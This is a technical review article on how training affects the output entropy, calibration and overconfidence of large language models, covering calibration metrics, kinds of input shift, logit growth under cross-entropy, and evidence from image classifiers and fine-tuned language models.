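# Output entropy, overconfidence and robustness to input shift in large language models

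## Entropy, confidence, calibration and input shift

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The entropy of this distribution measures how spread out the probability is. It is low when nearly all the probability is on one token and high when many tokens share it. A common hypothesis is that training lowers this entropy too much, and that a model with such concentrated predictions will fail when its inputs no longer resemble its training data.

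The hypothesis is that training lowers output entropy, that low entropy leads to overconfidence (assigning answers higher probabilities than their accuracy warrants), and that overconfidence causes failures on unfamiliar inputs. Each of these claims can be true or false independently of the others. Training may lower entropy because the model has learned more, in which case its low-entropy predictions are mostly right. A badly overconfident model may also lose no more accuracy on unfamiliar inputs than a less confident one.

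Early work did not always distinguish low entropy from overconfidence. In *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017) called a network overconfident when it places all its probability on a single class in the training set, which they considered a common symptom of overfitting. Adding a penalty on low entropy to the training loss improved accuracy in image classification, translation and speech recognition. But they used standard test sets, not deliberately shifted ones, so the results provide little evidence about unfamiliar inputs.

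In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked two image classifiers and Llama3-8B, an open language model that they fine-tuned on school science questions. In all three, confidence matched accuracy best early in training; further training added little accuracy and widened the mismatch. These results support the claim that training leads to overconfidence, but different measurements are needed to test whether overconfidence then causes failures elsewhere.

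### From logits to entropy

The last layer of a language model outputs a raw score, or logit, $z_i$ for each token $i$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Output probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. With two options, a difference of 2.2 gives the option with the larger logit a probability of 90%, and a difference of 1.1 gives it 75%. Dividing all logits by a number called the temperature changes these differences without changing the order of the options, so a temperature of 2 lowers the probability of the top answer from 90% to 75%.

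The Shannon entropy of the resulting distribution is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

The natural logarithm gives entropy in nats. Some papers use the base-2 logarithm and report bits; one bit is 0.69 nats. Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when all $K$ options are equally likely. With two options, entropy is 0.69 nats at 50–50, 0.56 at 75–25 and 0.33 at 90–10.

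Confidence is the probability that the model gives to its own answer, usually the largest $p_i$. With two options, confidence and entropy determine each other, but with more options the same confidence can occur with different entropies. For example, if a model gives its answer 60%, the entropy is 0.67 nats when one other option has the remaining 40%, and 2.5 nats when the 40% is split equally among a hundred other options.

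### Tokens, responses and answers

The formula for $H$ applies to any distribution, and a language model defines several. The most direct is the distribution over the next token. Multiplying next-token probabilities gives the probability of a whole response $y$ of $T$ tokens to an input $x$:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Entropy over whole responses is a sum over every text the model could write. The sum can't be computed exactly, so researchers estimate it from sampled responses, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains. Long responses tend to have more entropy than short ones because the entropies of successive tokens add up. Researchers often correct for this by averaging next-token entropy over the response. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) uses this average as a signal of confidence.

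Whether entropy is too low can depend on the level chosen. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compares a model's entropy over its own generations with its log loss on human text, the average negative log probability it assigns to what people wrote. The two should match, but earlier studies had found that entropy per step rises as a generation grows longer and errors accumulate. Entropy can therefore be too high in long texts, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

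Entropy over responses has another weakness: it counts differences of wording as uncertainty. A model that answers "Paris" half the time and "It's Paris" the other half has 0.69 nats of entropy over responses and no doubt about the capital of France. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, remove this variation by working with meanings. They sample ten responses to a question, group the responses that entail one another, and compute entropy over the groups:

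$$H_{\text{semantic}} = -\sum_c q_c \ln q_c$$

where $q_c$ is the probability of group $c$. The same samples yield a confidence. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, take the probability of the most likely group, so a model that answers Paris in seven samples and Rome in three has a confidence of 70% in Paris, with an entropy over answers of 0.61 nats. Neither number can expose an error that the model repeats every time. Ten identical wrong answers give an entropy of zero and a confidence of 100%, and Farquhar and colleagues accordingly offer their method only for errors that vary from sample to sample.

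### Probabilities and stated confidence

A model can also state its confidence in words or as a number when asked. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes between this stated confidence, token probabilities, and behaviour such as hedging or refusing to answer. Stated confidence matters in practice because users normally see only the text, but it is a poor guide to output entropy.

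*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that, in four models, stated confidence was a much better predictor of whether the model would later commit to its answer or abstain than of whether the answer was right. Calibrated token probabilities were more closely tied to correctness. Other comparisons have produced conflicting results about which signal is better, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that which one ranks higher can depend on how they are measured, even when the answers stay the same.

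Entropy tracks stated confidence even less closely than token probability does. In tests on Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found a positive correlation between stated confidence and token probability in 15 of 16 combinations of task and prompt. The relation between stated confidence and entropy over the answer options was generally weaker, and stated confidence often rose with entropy instead of falling. From here on, "confidence" means a probability unless it is described as stated or sampled.

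### Calibration and ranking

A model is calibrated when its confidence agrees with the share of its answers that are correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard definition. Write $\hat{Y}$ for the model's answer, $Y$ for the right one and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence. Perfect calibration requires

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0,1]$$

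Of 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. To measure departures from this, researchers sort $N$ answers into $M$ bins $B_m$ of similar confidence and average the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by its size. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N} \left| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

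ECE uses the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy, so an ECE of 0.20 may come from overconfidence or underconfidence. The signed difference, average confidence minus accuracy, is needed to distinguish them. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. A model can have an ECE of zero even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

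The Brier score corrects that last defect in part. With $y_i = 1$ for a right answer, $y_i = 0$ for a wrong one and $\hat{p}_i$ for the confidence, it is the mean squared error

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and a model gets the best expected score only by giving the true probabilities. The uninformative model in the last paragraph scores 0.21, whereas a model that gave 100% to every right answer and 0% to every wrong one would score zero. The Brier score therefore depends on both calibration and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

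AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, isolates that ability. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer, $x^+$, has a higher confidence $\hat{s}$ than a randomly chosen wrong one, $x^-$, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(\hat{s}(x^+) > \hat{s}(x^-)\big)$$

A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Farquhar and colleagues used this measure to compare how well their two kinds of entropy detect wrong answers. Across 30 combinations of task and model, entropy over meanings averaged 0.790 and entropy over word sequences averaged 0.691.

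AUROC depends only on how a model's confidences rank its right and wrong answers, so, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, a model that raises all its confidences by the same amount keeps the same AUROC. A model can therefore rank its answers perfectly and still be very overconfident. Suppose it answers 100 questions, gets 60 right, and gives 99% confidence to each right answer and 95% to each wrong one. Its AUROC is 1, but its average confidence is 97.4%, more than 37 points above its accuracy.

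In practice, too, a confidence estimate can have a good AUROC and a poor ECE, or the reverse. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested ten ways of estimating confidence on 11 language models. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, one estimate based on token probabilities had a very poor average ECE of 0.58 but a good AUROC of 0.86. On the science questions of SciQ, an estimate based on the models' attention heads had an ECE of only 0.02 but an AUROC of 0.55, barely above chance.

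Some authors use "calibration" to mean how well confidence ranks outputs by quality. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports that fine-tuning worsened calibration in this sense in 112 of 216 configurations and improved it in 104. This result does not show that confidence rose above accuracy.

Developers publish little on either property. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent model families or releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures.

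### Low entropy without a change in overconfidence, and the reverse

Suppose a model answers 100 two-option questions on familiar inputs, assigns 90% probability to each answer it chooses, and gets 70 right. On 100 shifted questions, it again assigns 90% to each chosen answer but gets only 50 right.

| | Familiar inputs | Shifted inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 90% | 90% |
| Entropy per answer | 0.33 nats | 0.33 nats |
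| Accuracy | 70% | 50% |
| Confidence minus accuracy | 20 points | 40 points |
| ECE | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Log loss | 0.76 nats | 1.20 nats |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Entropy is the same in both columns while the confidence gap doubles from 20 to 40 points, so measuring entropy alone would miss the change. This happens because entropy depends only on the model's predictions, while overconfidence also depends on how many of them are right.

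A model can also have low entropy without being overconfident. If it gives 99% to each of 100 such answers and gets 99 right, its entropy is only 0.06 nats and its confidence matches its accuracy. A model that gives each answer 60% and gets 50 right has a high entropy, 0.67 nats, but is overconfident by 10 points. The table also does not show that low entropy caused the 20 lost answers. Showing this would require changing the entropy of otherwise similar models and comparing their accuracy on the shifted questions.

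### Kinds of input shift

An input shift is a difference between test inputs and the inputs in a model's training or tuning data. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli et al., 2022) describes such differences by factoring the distribution of inputs $x$ and correct outputs $y$ as $p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$. In the simplest case, covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes and $p(y \mid x)$ does not, so the questions are new but the same question would still have the same answer. Five kinds of input shift recur in work on language models.

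- Rewording keeps the meaning and changes the text. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, put paraphrased questions to 13 models. Average accuracy typically moved by 0 to 5 points, yet up to 23% of questions changed between right and wrong.
- A change of domain brings new topics or a new style. A model tuned on product reviews may have to sort customers' messages to a bank.
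- A change of language is the shift when a model tuned on English examples has to do the same task in Japanese. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) applies it to confidence estimates, for instance by fitting them on maths problems in Romance languages and testing them on other languages.
- Missing information leaves a question with several reasonable readings, such as "When did the president take office?" with no country or year.
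- A new task asks for a different operation. Hupkes and colleagues describe experiments that fine-tune a model on prompts from one set of tasks and test it on another.

Missing information differs from the rest in what a good model should do. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the correct prediction as a mixture over the possible readings $z$:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(y \mid z, x)\, p(z \mid x)$$

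If a question has two equally likely readings, each with a different but certain answer, the right entropy over answers is 0.69 nats. A model that assigns 99% probability to one reading's answer has too little entropy, even if it can answer both readings correctly. Rewording a question does not change the right distribution over answers, so extra entropy would be no improvement.

Researchers often cannot tell how far a test departs from a large model's training data, because developers seldom release the pretraining text. They may know that a question differs from the fine-tuning examples but not whether the pretraining text contained something similar. According to *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), language models withstand mild shifts fairly well because their training data is broad, but can lose accuracy abruptly on severe ones, such as a different language or highly specialised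 jargon.

Any of these shifts can damage accuracy, calibration or both. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) describes the ideal response, in which entropy rises as accuracy falls and calibration doesn't change. If a model's confidence and accuracy both fall from 90% to 60%, it loses a third of its correct answers but remains calibrated. Its robustness is poor, but users can still judge from its probabilities how far to trust it.

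Calibration on shifted inputs can also improve without the model becoming more robust. In *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a study of language models that choose among given options, fine-tuning Qwen3-4B cut its average ECE on shifted inputs from 0.182 to 0.126, while its accuracy on them stayed at about 80%.

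## How minimising cross-entropy changes output entropy

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers) both normally minimise cross-entropy loss, the log loss on the training text. As this loss falls, the model's entropy over tokens usually falls too. Entropy can fall because the model predicts the text better, which is not a problem, or because it becomes more confident on training examples it already gets right, which makes it overconfident on new ones.

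### Two parts of the expected loss

Take a context $x$, let $p_x$ be the true distribution of the next token and let $q_x$ be the model's prediction. Adding and subtracting $\sum_y p_x(y) \ln p_x(y)$ splits the expected loss in that context into two terms:

$$-\sum_y p_x(y) \ln q_x(y) = \underbrace{-\sum_y p_x(y) \ln p_x(y)}_{H(p_x)} + \underbrace{\sum_y p_x(y) \ln \frac{p_x(y)}{q_x(y)}}_{\text{KL}(p_x \| q_x)}$$

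Averaging over contexts gives the form that Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, use:

$$L(q) = \mathbb{E}_X H(p_X) + \mathbb{E}_X \text{KL}(p_X \| q_X)$$

The first term is the irreducible entropy of the text, which remains even for a perfect model because people could have continued most sentences in more than one way. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the model's predicted distribution is from the true distribution. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal.

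The expected loss is therefore lowest at the true distribution, whatever its entropy. Suppose the true probabilities of two options are 75% and 25%. A model that predicts 50–50 has an expected loss 0.13 nats above the minimum, and one that predicts 95–5 has an expected loss 0.23 nats above it. Cross-entropy penalises predictions that are too spread out as well as those that are too concentrated, provided that the loss is averaged over the true distribution.

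Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared public language models on recent web text, putting the irreducible term of the loss at about 0.32 nats per byte, with a plausible range of 0.26 to 0.33. Each model family's remaining, reducible loss fell as a power of the number of parameters, with exponents between 0.19 and 0.31. At an exponent of 0.25, a model with ten times as many parameters has 56% as much reducible loss.

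### When loss equals entropy

For a fully calibrated model, a lower expected loss requires a lower mean entropy. Full calibration is stricter than the definition in the previous section, because it concerns the probability of every token and not only that of the model's top answer. Collect all the contexts in which the model makes exactly the same prediction $q$. If the model is fully calibrated, the tokens that come next in those contexts follow the distribution $q$. The expected loss within the group is then $-\sum_y q(y) \ln q(y)$, which is the entropy of $q$. Averaging over all such groups gives

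$$L(q) = \mathbb{E}_X H(q_X)$$

A model can be calibrated even if it ignores the context. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give the example of a model that always predicts the overall frequency of each token. Suppose a text has two tokens, A and B, and two equally common kinds of context. A follows 90% of the time in one kind, and B follows 90% of the time in the other. The model that ignores context always predicts 50–50, so its entropy and loss are both 0.69 nats. If training teaches it to distinguish the contexts, it predicts 90–10 in one and 10–90 in the other, and its entropy and loss both fall to 0.33 nats without it becoming overconfident.

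When a model is not calibrated, the loss contains a third term. Let $c(q_X)$ be the actual distribution of next tokens in contexts where the model predicts $q_X$. Then

$$L(q) = \underbrace{H(Y \mid X)}_{\text{irreducible}} + \underbrace{I(Y; X \mid q_X)}_{\text{missed information}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_X \text{KL}(c(q_X) \| q_X)}_{\text{calibration error}}$$

The middle term is the information about the next token that is in the context but missing from the model's predictions. It was 0.37 nats for the model that ignored context and zero for the model that used it. In a calibrated model, mean entropy is the sum of the first two terms, so a model whose mean entropy is below the irreducible entropy is miscalibrated.

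Comparing a model's held-out loss with its mean output entropy is a simple test for overconfidence. The two are equal if the model is fully calibrated, and a loss above the entropy means that tokens given low probability occur more often than predicted. Both are averages over a particular distribution of contexts, so they can be equal on text like the training data but differ on shifted inputs.

### Why training examples reward ever larger logits

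Developers don't have the true distribution. A training example supplies a single next token, so its target is one-hot: 1 for the token that occurred and 0 for all others. With label $y$, logits $z_i$ and softmax probabilities $q_i$, the loss on one example is

$$\ell = -\ln q_y = -z_y + \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Its gradient with respect to each logit is the prediction minus the target:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_i} = q_i - t_i, \qquad t_i = \begin{cases} 1 & i = y \\ 0 & i \neq y \end{cases}$$

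With finite logits, softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so $q_y$ stays below 1 and the gradient never reaches zero. As Hui, Belkin and Wright (2023) note in *Cut your Losses with Squentropy*, the loss approaches its minimum only as the logit of the correct class goes to infinity.

This does harm when a context occurs only once, because its single continuation looks certain even if the writer might easily have chosen another. It would do no harm if the same context occurred many times with different continuations, because the average gradient would then be the prediction minus the observed frequencies, which reaches zero at finite logits.

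A model can lower the loss on such examples without changing any of its answers, by multiplying all its logits by a factor $k$. The loss then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\ell}{dk} = \sum_i q_i z_i - z_y$$

The sum is the average logit, weighted by the model's probabilities. If the label has the highest logit, this average is smaller than $z_y$, so increasing $k$ lowers the loss. Once the model ranks the label first on every training example, increasing $k$ lowers the loss on all of them, so no finite $k$ minimises it. Misclassified training examples limit this growth, because large logits increase the loss on each of them.

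Suppose a model gives three options logits of 2, 1 and 0 in some context, and the resulting probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% are also the true frequencies. The training set contains one example of this context, and its label is the first option.

| | Original logits | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 66.5% | 86.7% | 95.0% |
| Accuracy on new examples | 66.5% | 66.5% | 66.5% |
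| Entropy | 0.83 nats | 0.44 nats | 0.21 nats |
| Loss on the training example | 0.41 nats | 0.14 nats | 0.05 nats |
| Expected loss on new examples | 0.83 nats | 0.99 nats | 1.33 nats |

With the original logits, the model is calibrated, so its expected loss equals its entropy. Tripling the logits cuts the training loss from 0.41 to 0.05 nats but raises the expected loss on new examples by 0.49 nats, to 1.33. The whole increase is calibration error. Nearly all of the 1.33 nats comes from the third of cases in which an option other than the model's top choice is correct. Each further multiple of the original logits adds about 0.42 nats to the expected loss, while accuracy stays the same.

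Real networks can have logits that are too large by similar factors. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, trained 11 image and text classifiers with cross-entropy and searched for the temperature that minimised each one's calibration error. The best temperatures were between 1.4 and 3.4.

### Evidence from image classifiers

Researchers first studied this kind of overfitting in image classifiers, which usually train on the same labelled pictures many times. Guo and colleagues tracked a 110-layer network as it trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. When they lowered the learning rate at epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass over the training set), test error and test loss dropped immediately. The network then overfitted the loss but not accuracy, as test loss rose again for the rest of training while test error fell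 from 29% to 27%.

They also found that calibration error grew with network depth and width, and suggested that larger networks have more capacity to keep lowering the training loss by becoming more confident. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced calibration error, and stronger decay kept improving calibration well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. They did not claim that these factors cause miscalibration, but both results fit the logit-scaling argument.

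Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) supplied a theory in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. They studied linear classifiers on separable data, meaning data on which some linear classifier gets every training example right. They proved that after $t$ steps of gradient descent the weight vector behaves as

$$\mathbf{w}(t) = \hat{\mathbf{w}} \ln t + \boldsymbol{\rho}(t)$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ points in the direction that separates the classes by the widest margin, and the remainder $\boldsymbol{\rho}(t)$ grows far more slowly than the first term. The direction of the weights settles, and the direction alone decides which class the model picks. Their length keeps growing, and all the logits grow with it. Training loss falls in proportion to $1/t$. If the widest-margin classifier gets even one validation example wrong, validation loss eventually rises at least in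 proportion to $\ln t$.

The theorem covers linear models, but Soudry and colleagues saw the same pattern in a convolutional network they trained for 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, a similar set of images in ten classes.

| Epoch | 50 | 400 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of the weights | 13.6 | 20.3 | 27.5 |
| Training loss | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.00003 |
| Training error | 4% | 0.07% | 0% |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.18 |
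| Validation error | 12.4% | 9.1% | 8.9% |

They concluded that the rising validation loss did not mean the model was getting worse, and advised developers to watch validation error instead. That advice is sound for someone who needs only the answers, but the network did get worse for anyone relying on its probabilities, since its loss on new images more than doubled. The network became more accurate while its probabilities deteriorated, which is also evidence against a simple link between overconfidence and failure, at least without input shift.

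Mukhoti and colleagues trained a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs and found that its test loss began to rise after epoch 150. Only the misclassified test images caused the rise; the loss on correctly classified images kept falling. Entropy fell for both groups throughout training, so the network was growing more confident in its wrong answers as well as its right ones.

They attributed this to growth in the weights and tested it by measuring the norm of the last layer. They also trained three networks with focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that the model already predicts confidently. The cross-entropy network started with the smallest norm of the four, but its norm overtook the others between epochs 150 and 250, as the networks began to lose calibration. This timing supports the explanation, but changing the loss also changes what a network learns, so the comparison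 doesn't isolate the effect of weight size.

A network can have a low calibration error on its training set and still be overconfident on test data. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (Morosini, Gjika and colleagues, 2026) explains this using the margin, which is the label's logit minus the highest other logit. Minimising cross-entropy increases the margins of training examples, but nothing in training raises the margin of a misclassified test example, which is negative by definition. In the paper's experiments with small CIFAR-10 networks, the Muon optimiser produced unusually large training margins. Calibration error fell almost to zero on the training images, but the networks remained severely overconfident on test images.

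### Finite data and early stopping

Overconfidence is extreme when the training data are separable, but a milder form appears even when they are not. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) finds that logistic regression is still overconfident when there are many more examples than parameters, with a calibration error of order $d/n$ for $d$ parameters and $n$ examples.

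When a model has more parameters than training examples, the length of training also matters. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, studied this case with noisy labels, where the model can fit every training label but no classifier can always be right on new data. They proved that if gradient descent runs indefinitely, the expected loss on new data grows without limit and calibration error stays above a positive constant. If it stops at the right time, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the training set grows.

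Accuracy can also suffer in these problems. For one class of them, Wu and colleagues showed that any model that fits every training label needs exponentially many examples to come close to the best possible accuracy, while an early-stopped model needs only polynomially many. The image classifiers, by contrast, became more accurate as their loss overfitted. Label noise is a likely reason for the difference, since a model that fits noisy labels learns their errors as well as becoming more confident.

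Ji, Li and Telgarsky (2021), in *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent*, had already proved a similar result for shallow neural networks. They showed that with early stopping, the networks' predictions can come arbitrarily close to the true probabilities, but they did not show that early stopping is necessary.

Finding the right time to stop is harder in practice, because the stopping time in the theorem of Wu and colleagues depends on the true parameters, which no developer knows. Mukhoti and colleagues tried choosing the point at which validation calibration error was lowest. This improved their cross-entropy network's calibration on test images but gave a significantly higher test error, because calibration was best before the network had finished learning to classify.

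### One pass over vast data, or many passes over little

The experiment most relevant to language models compares repeated data with fresh data. In *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to tell cars from trucks, using a synthetic collection of five million images. They showed the network either 10,000 images 100 times each or a million different images once each, for the same total.

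With fresh images, the calibration error on test data stayed at or below about 0.05 throughout. With repeated images, it was equally low at first, even while the network misclassified more than 20% of test images. It then rose as training error fell further below test error, and ended close to the test error. This is expected when a model gives nearly 100% confidence to every prediction, because confidence minus accuracy is then close to the error rate.

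Carrell and colleagues summarised the pattern in two empirical rules, neither of which they presented as universal. The first is that networks trained with cross-entropy have almost no calibration error on their training data. The second is that the difference between test and training calibration error is no larger than the difference between test and training classification error. Morosini and colleagues later found that training calibration error rose for a while before it fell, so the first rule can fail partway through training.

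Fresh data help prevent overconfidence because, in a single pass, the model has not yet fitted the examples in the next batch. Over many fresh examples of a given kind of context, the average gradient with respect to the logits is the model's prediction minus the true distribution, which is zero when the two match. If the logits grow too large, high-loss examples in the next batches bring them back down. On repeated data, the model can fit the individual labels, which removes the high losses that would otherwise reduce the logits.

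Unlike an image with one label, the same text context can recur in a training set with different continuations (Thrampoulidis, 2024, *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*). For example, "She is excellent at her role as a" might precede "doctor" in one document and "lawyer" in another. The training loss then cannot fall below the entropy of the observed continuations.

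Thrampoulidis proved that, in a linear model able to reach this floor, gradient descent sets the logit differences between observed tokens to match their relative frequencies. If "doctor" occurs twice as often as "lawyer", its logit settles 0.69 higher. The weights still grow without limit, but this growth only pushes the probability of tokens that never followed the context towards zero. This can still produce overconfidence, because a token missing from a small sample may be a good continuation.

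The proof keeps the representation of each context fixed, whereas a real language model learns it. Long contexts also rarely repeat exactly, so a passage of a thousand tokens will usually have only one continuation in the training data. For such contexts, calibration has to come from what the model learns across many similar passages and from not training on the same passage too often.

Pretraining on a vast corpus in roughly one pass meets these conditions fairly well. The model keeps seeing new examples, and much of the text is too unpredictable for it to always rank the actual next token first. Its entropy should therefore fall mainly because it uses more of the information in the context. Consistent with this, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that recalibrating 45 pretrained checkpoints lowered their held-out loss by less than 0.34%. Pretraining that repeated a small corpus many times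 would not meet these conditions.

Fine-tuning for several epochs on a few thousand examples is closer to the repeated-image experiment. The loss function is often the same as in pretraining, and Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) argue in *Know When You're Wrong* that minimising it promotes calibration in both stages if the training data are representative. Their argument holds for the expected loss over the true distribution, but fine-tuning minimises the loss on a finite sample, which a large model can often fit almost completely. After that, larger logits can keep lowering the training loss while the model's probabilities on new questions get worse.

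## Overconfidence after pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

According to *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026), base models, which have only been pretrained, are fairly well calibrated on both the next token and whole answers to questions. This fits the previous section's finding that recalibrating them barely lowers their loss. Serious overconfidence must therefore come mostly from later training or from inputs unlike the pretraining text.

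A small experiment shows that calibration can worsen even in ordinary next-token training. For *Phases of Uncertainty*, Durai (2025) trained GPT-2, a small early language model, on Wikipedia text for 3,000 steps. In the second half of training, average token entropy fell from 1.35 to 1.30 nats while ECE rose from 0.0049 to 0.0058. ECE was higher on news articles, where it rose from 0.033 to 0.040. These changes fit the hypothesis, but the final error on Wikipedia text was only about half a percentage point.

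### Too much entropy in long texts

These measurements use contexts that people wrote. When a model writes a long text, it continues its own output, and Cao and colleagues measured how this affects entropy. They tested base models from four families, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. The models were given the first 128 tokens of a Wikipedia passage, a story or a solution to a programming problem, and continued it for up to 1,024 tokens. Cao and colleagues then compared the average entropy at each step with the model's log loss at the same position in the human-written original.

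If a model is calibrated in this sense, its log loss on human text matches the next-token entropy of its generated text at every step. In the experiment, log loss stayed flat or fell slightly, while entropy rose as the generated text grew longer. Base models therefore have too much entropy over long generations.

The usual explanation is that errors accumulate. A model occasionally samples a token that it rarely saw in training. That token becomes part of the context, which now looks less like the training text, and the predictions that follow become more spread out. In a simplified version of this process, the model derails with a small probability $q$ at each step, and derailing raises its entropy by a constant $C$. Its expected entropy at step $t$ is then approximately

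$$H_t \approx H_0 + q\,t\,C$$

so the excess grows in proportion to the length of the text. This is a form of input shift that the model creates for itself, and it makes the model less confident. The hypothesis would predict that confidence stays high.

The simplified process may explain why larger models improve only slowly. If the $i$-th most common token has a frequency proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, then after training on $m$ tokens, the chance of generating a token that appeared only once in training shrinks as $m^{1/\alpha - 1}$. For ordinary text, $\alpha$ is close to 1, so this chance barely falls as the training data grow. For the code dataset, $\alpha$ was about 1.5, so the exponent is about $-0.33$.

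The measured exponents were similar. In the newer model families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, the gap between entropy and log loss shrank as models grew, with an exponent of about –0.13 on text and –0.35 on code. In the older families, Llama 2 and Pythia, the exponents were about 0 and –0.2. At an exponent of –0.10, cutting the gap tenfold would take ten billion times as much data. The experiment used only two text datasets and one code dataset, so it is weak evidence that rare tokens are the cause.

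### Instruction tuning lowers entropy

Sampling at a temperature below 1 reduces the excess entropy but raises log loss on human text, because the model gives less probability to the uncommon continuations that people sometimes write. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which trains a base model to follow requests, has the same two effects. In the Qwen2.5 family, both effects were stronger in larger models, and the largest tuned models ended up with entropy below their log loss, making them overconfident by this measure.

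Too little entropy also harms the text. In samples from the base version of Qwen2.5-14B, medium-entropy passages were the best. High-entropy passages were incoherent, and low-entropy passages were repetitive or copied word for word from training text. Some reduction in entropy therefore improves the text, and it helps explain how tuned models can write long, coherent answers even though their base versions accumulate errors.

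The result for the largest models is tentative. The pattern with size did not hold across model families, and in Llama 3 instruction tuning appeared to increase the gap between entropy and log loss, though Cao and colleagues suspect that faulty tokenizer settings caused this. Developers also usually apply preference tuning after supervised fine-tuning and before release, so comparing released models cannot separate the effects of the two stages.

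The trade-off between entropy and log loss may be avoidable. Cao and colleagues proved that a model can match its entropy to its log loss without raising the log loss, if it is possible to train accurate predictors of future entropy. Their procedure adjusts the probability of each candidate token based on the expected entropy of the text that follows it. It can therefore avoid tokens that tend to lead to incoherent text, whereas ordinary temperature scaling uses only each token's own logit. But the procedure is impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every candidate token at every step.

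### Fewer problems solved with many samples

Fine-tuning for several epochs on a small dataset produces overconfidence more directly. In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3-8B on 12,000 mathematics problems from the MATH dataset and tested it on 500 others. They trained it with cross-entropy to give the final answer without any working.

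They measured pass@N, the chance that at least one of $N$ sampled answers is correct. This matters when an automatic check can pick out the right answer, as with computer programs that have tests or proofs in a formal language. If the model gives the correct answer to a problem a probability of $p$, then for that problem

$$\text{pass@}N = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

and the overall score is the average over all problems.

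| | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sample | 4.4% | 5.3% | 6.5% | 7.4% |
| 16 samples | 30.0% | 31.4% | 28.7% | 22.9% |
| 256 samples | 65.2% | 64.5% | 54.5% | 44.5% |
| About 4,000 samples | 82.5% | 80.0% | 79.2% | 63.0% |

Accuracy from one sample rose with every epoch, while the chance of finding a correct answer among 256 samples (pass@256) fell by almost a third. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 showed a similar pattern, with pass@256 falling from 68.8% to 44.2%.

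This could not happen on a single problem, because raising $p$ raises pass@N for every $N$. Chen and colleagues explain the difference with a two-problem example. One model is certain of the right answer to the first problem and of a wrong answer to the second, so it scores 50% however many samples it draws. Another model gives the right answer a probability of 10% on both problems. It scores 10% with one sample and 52% with seven, and approaches 100% as the number of samples grows. Fine-tuning made Llama more like the first model. The fine-tuned model solved some problems more reliably but almost never sampled the right answer to others.

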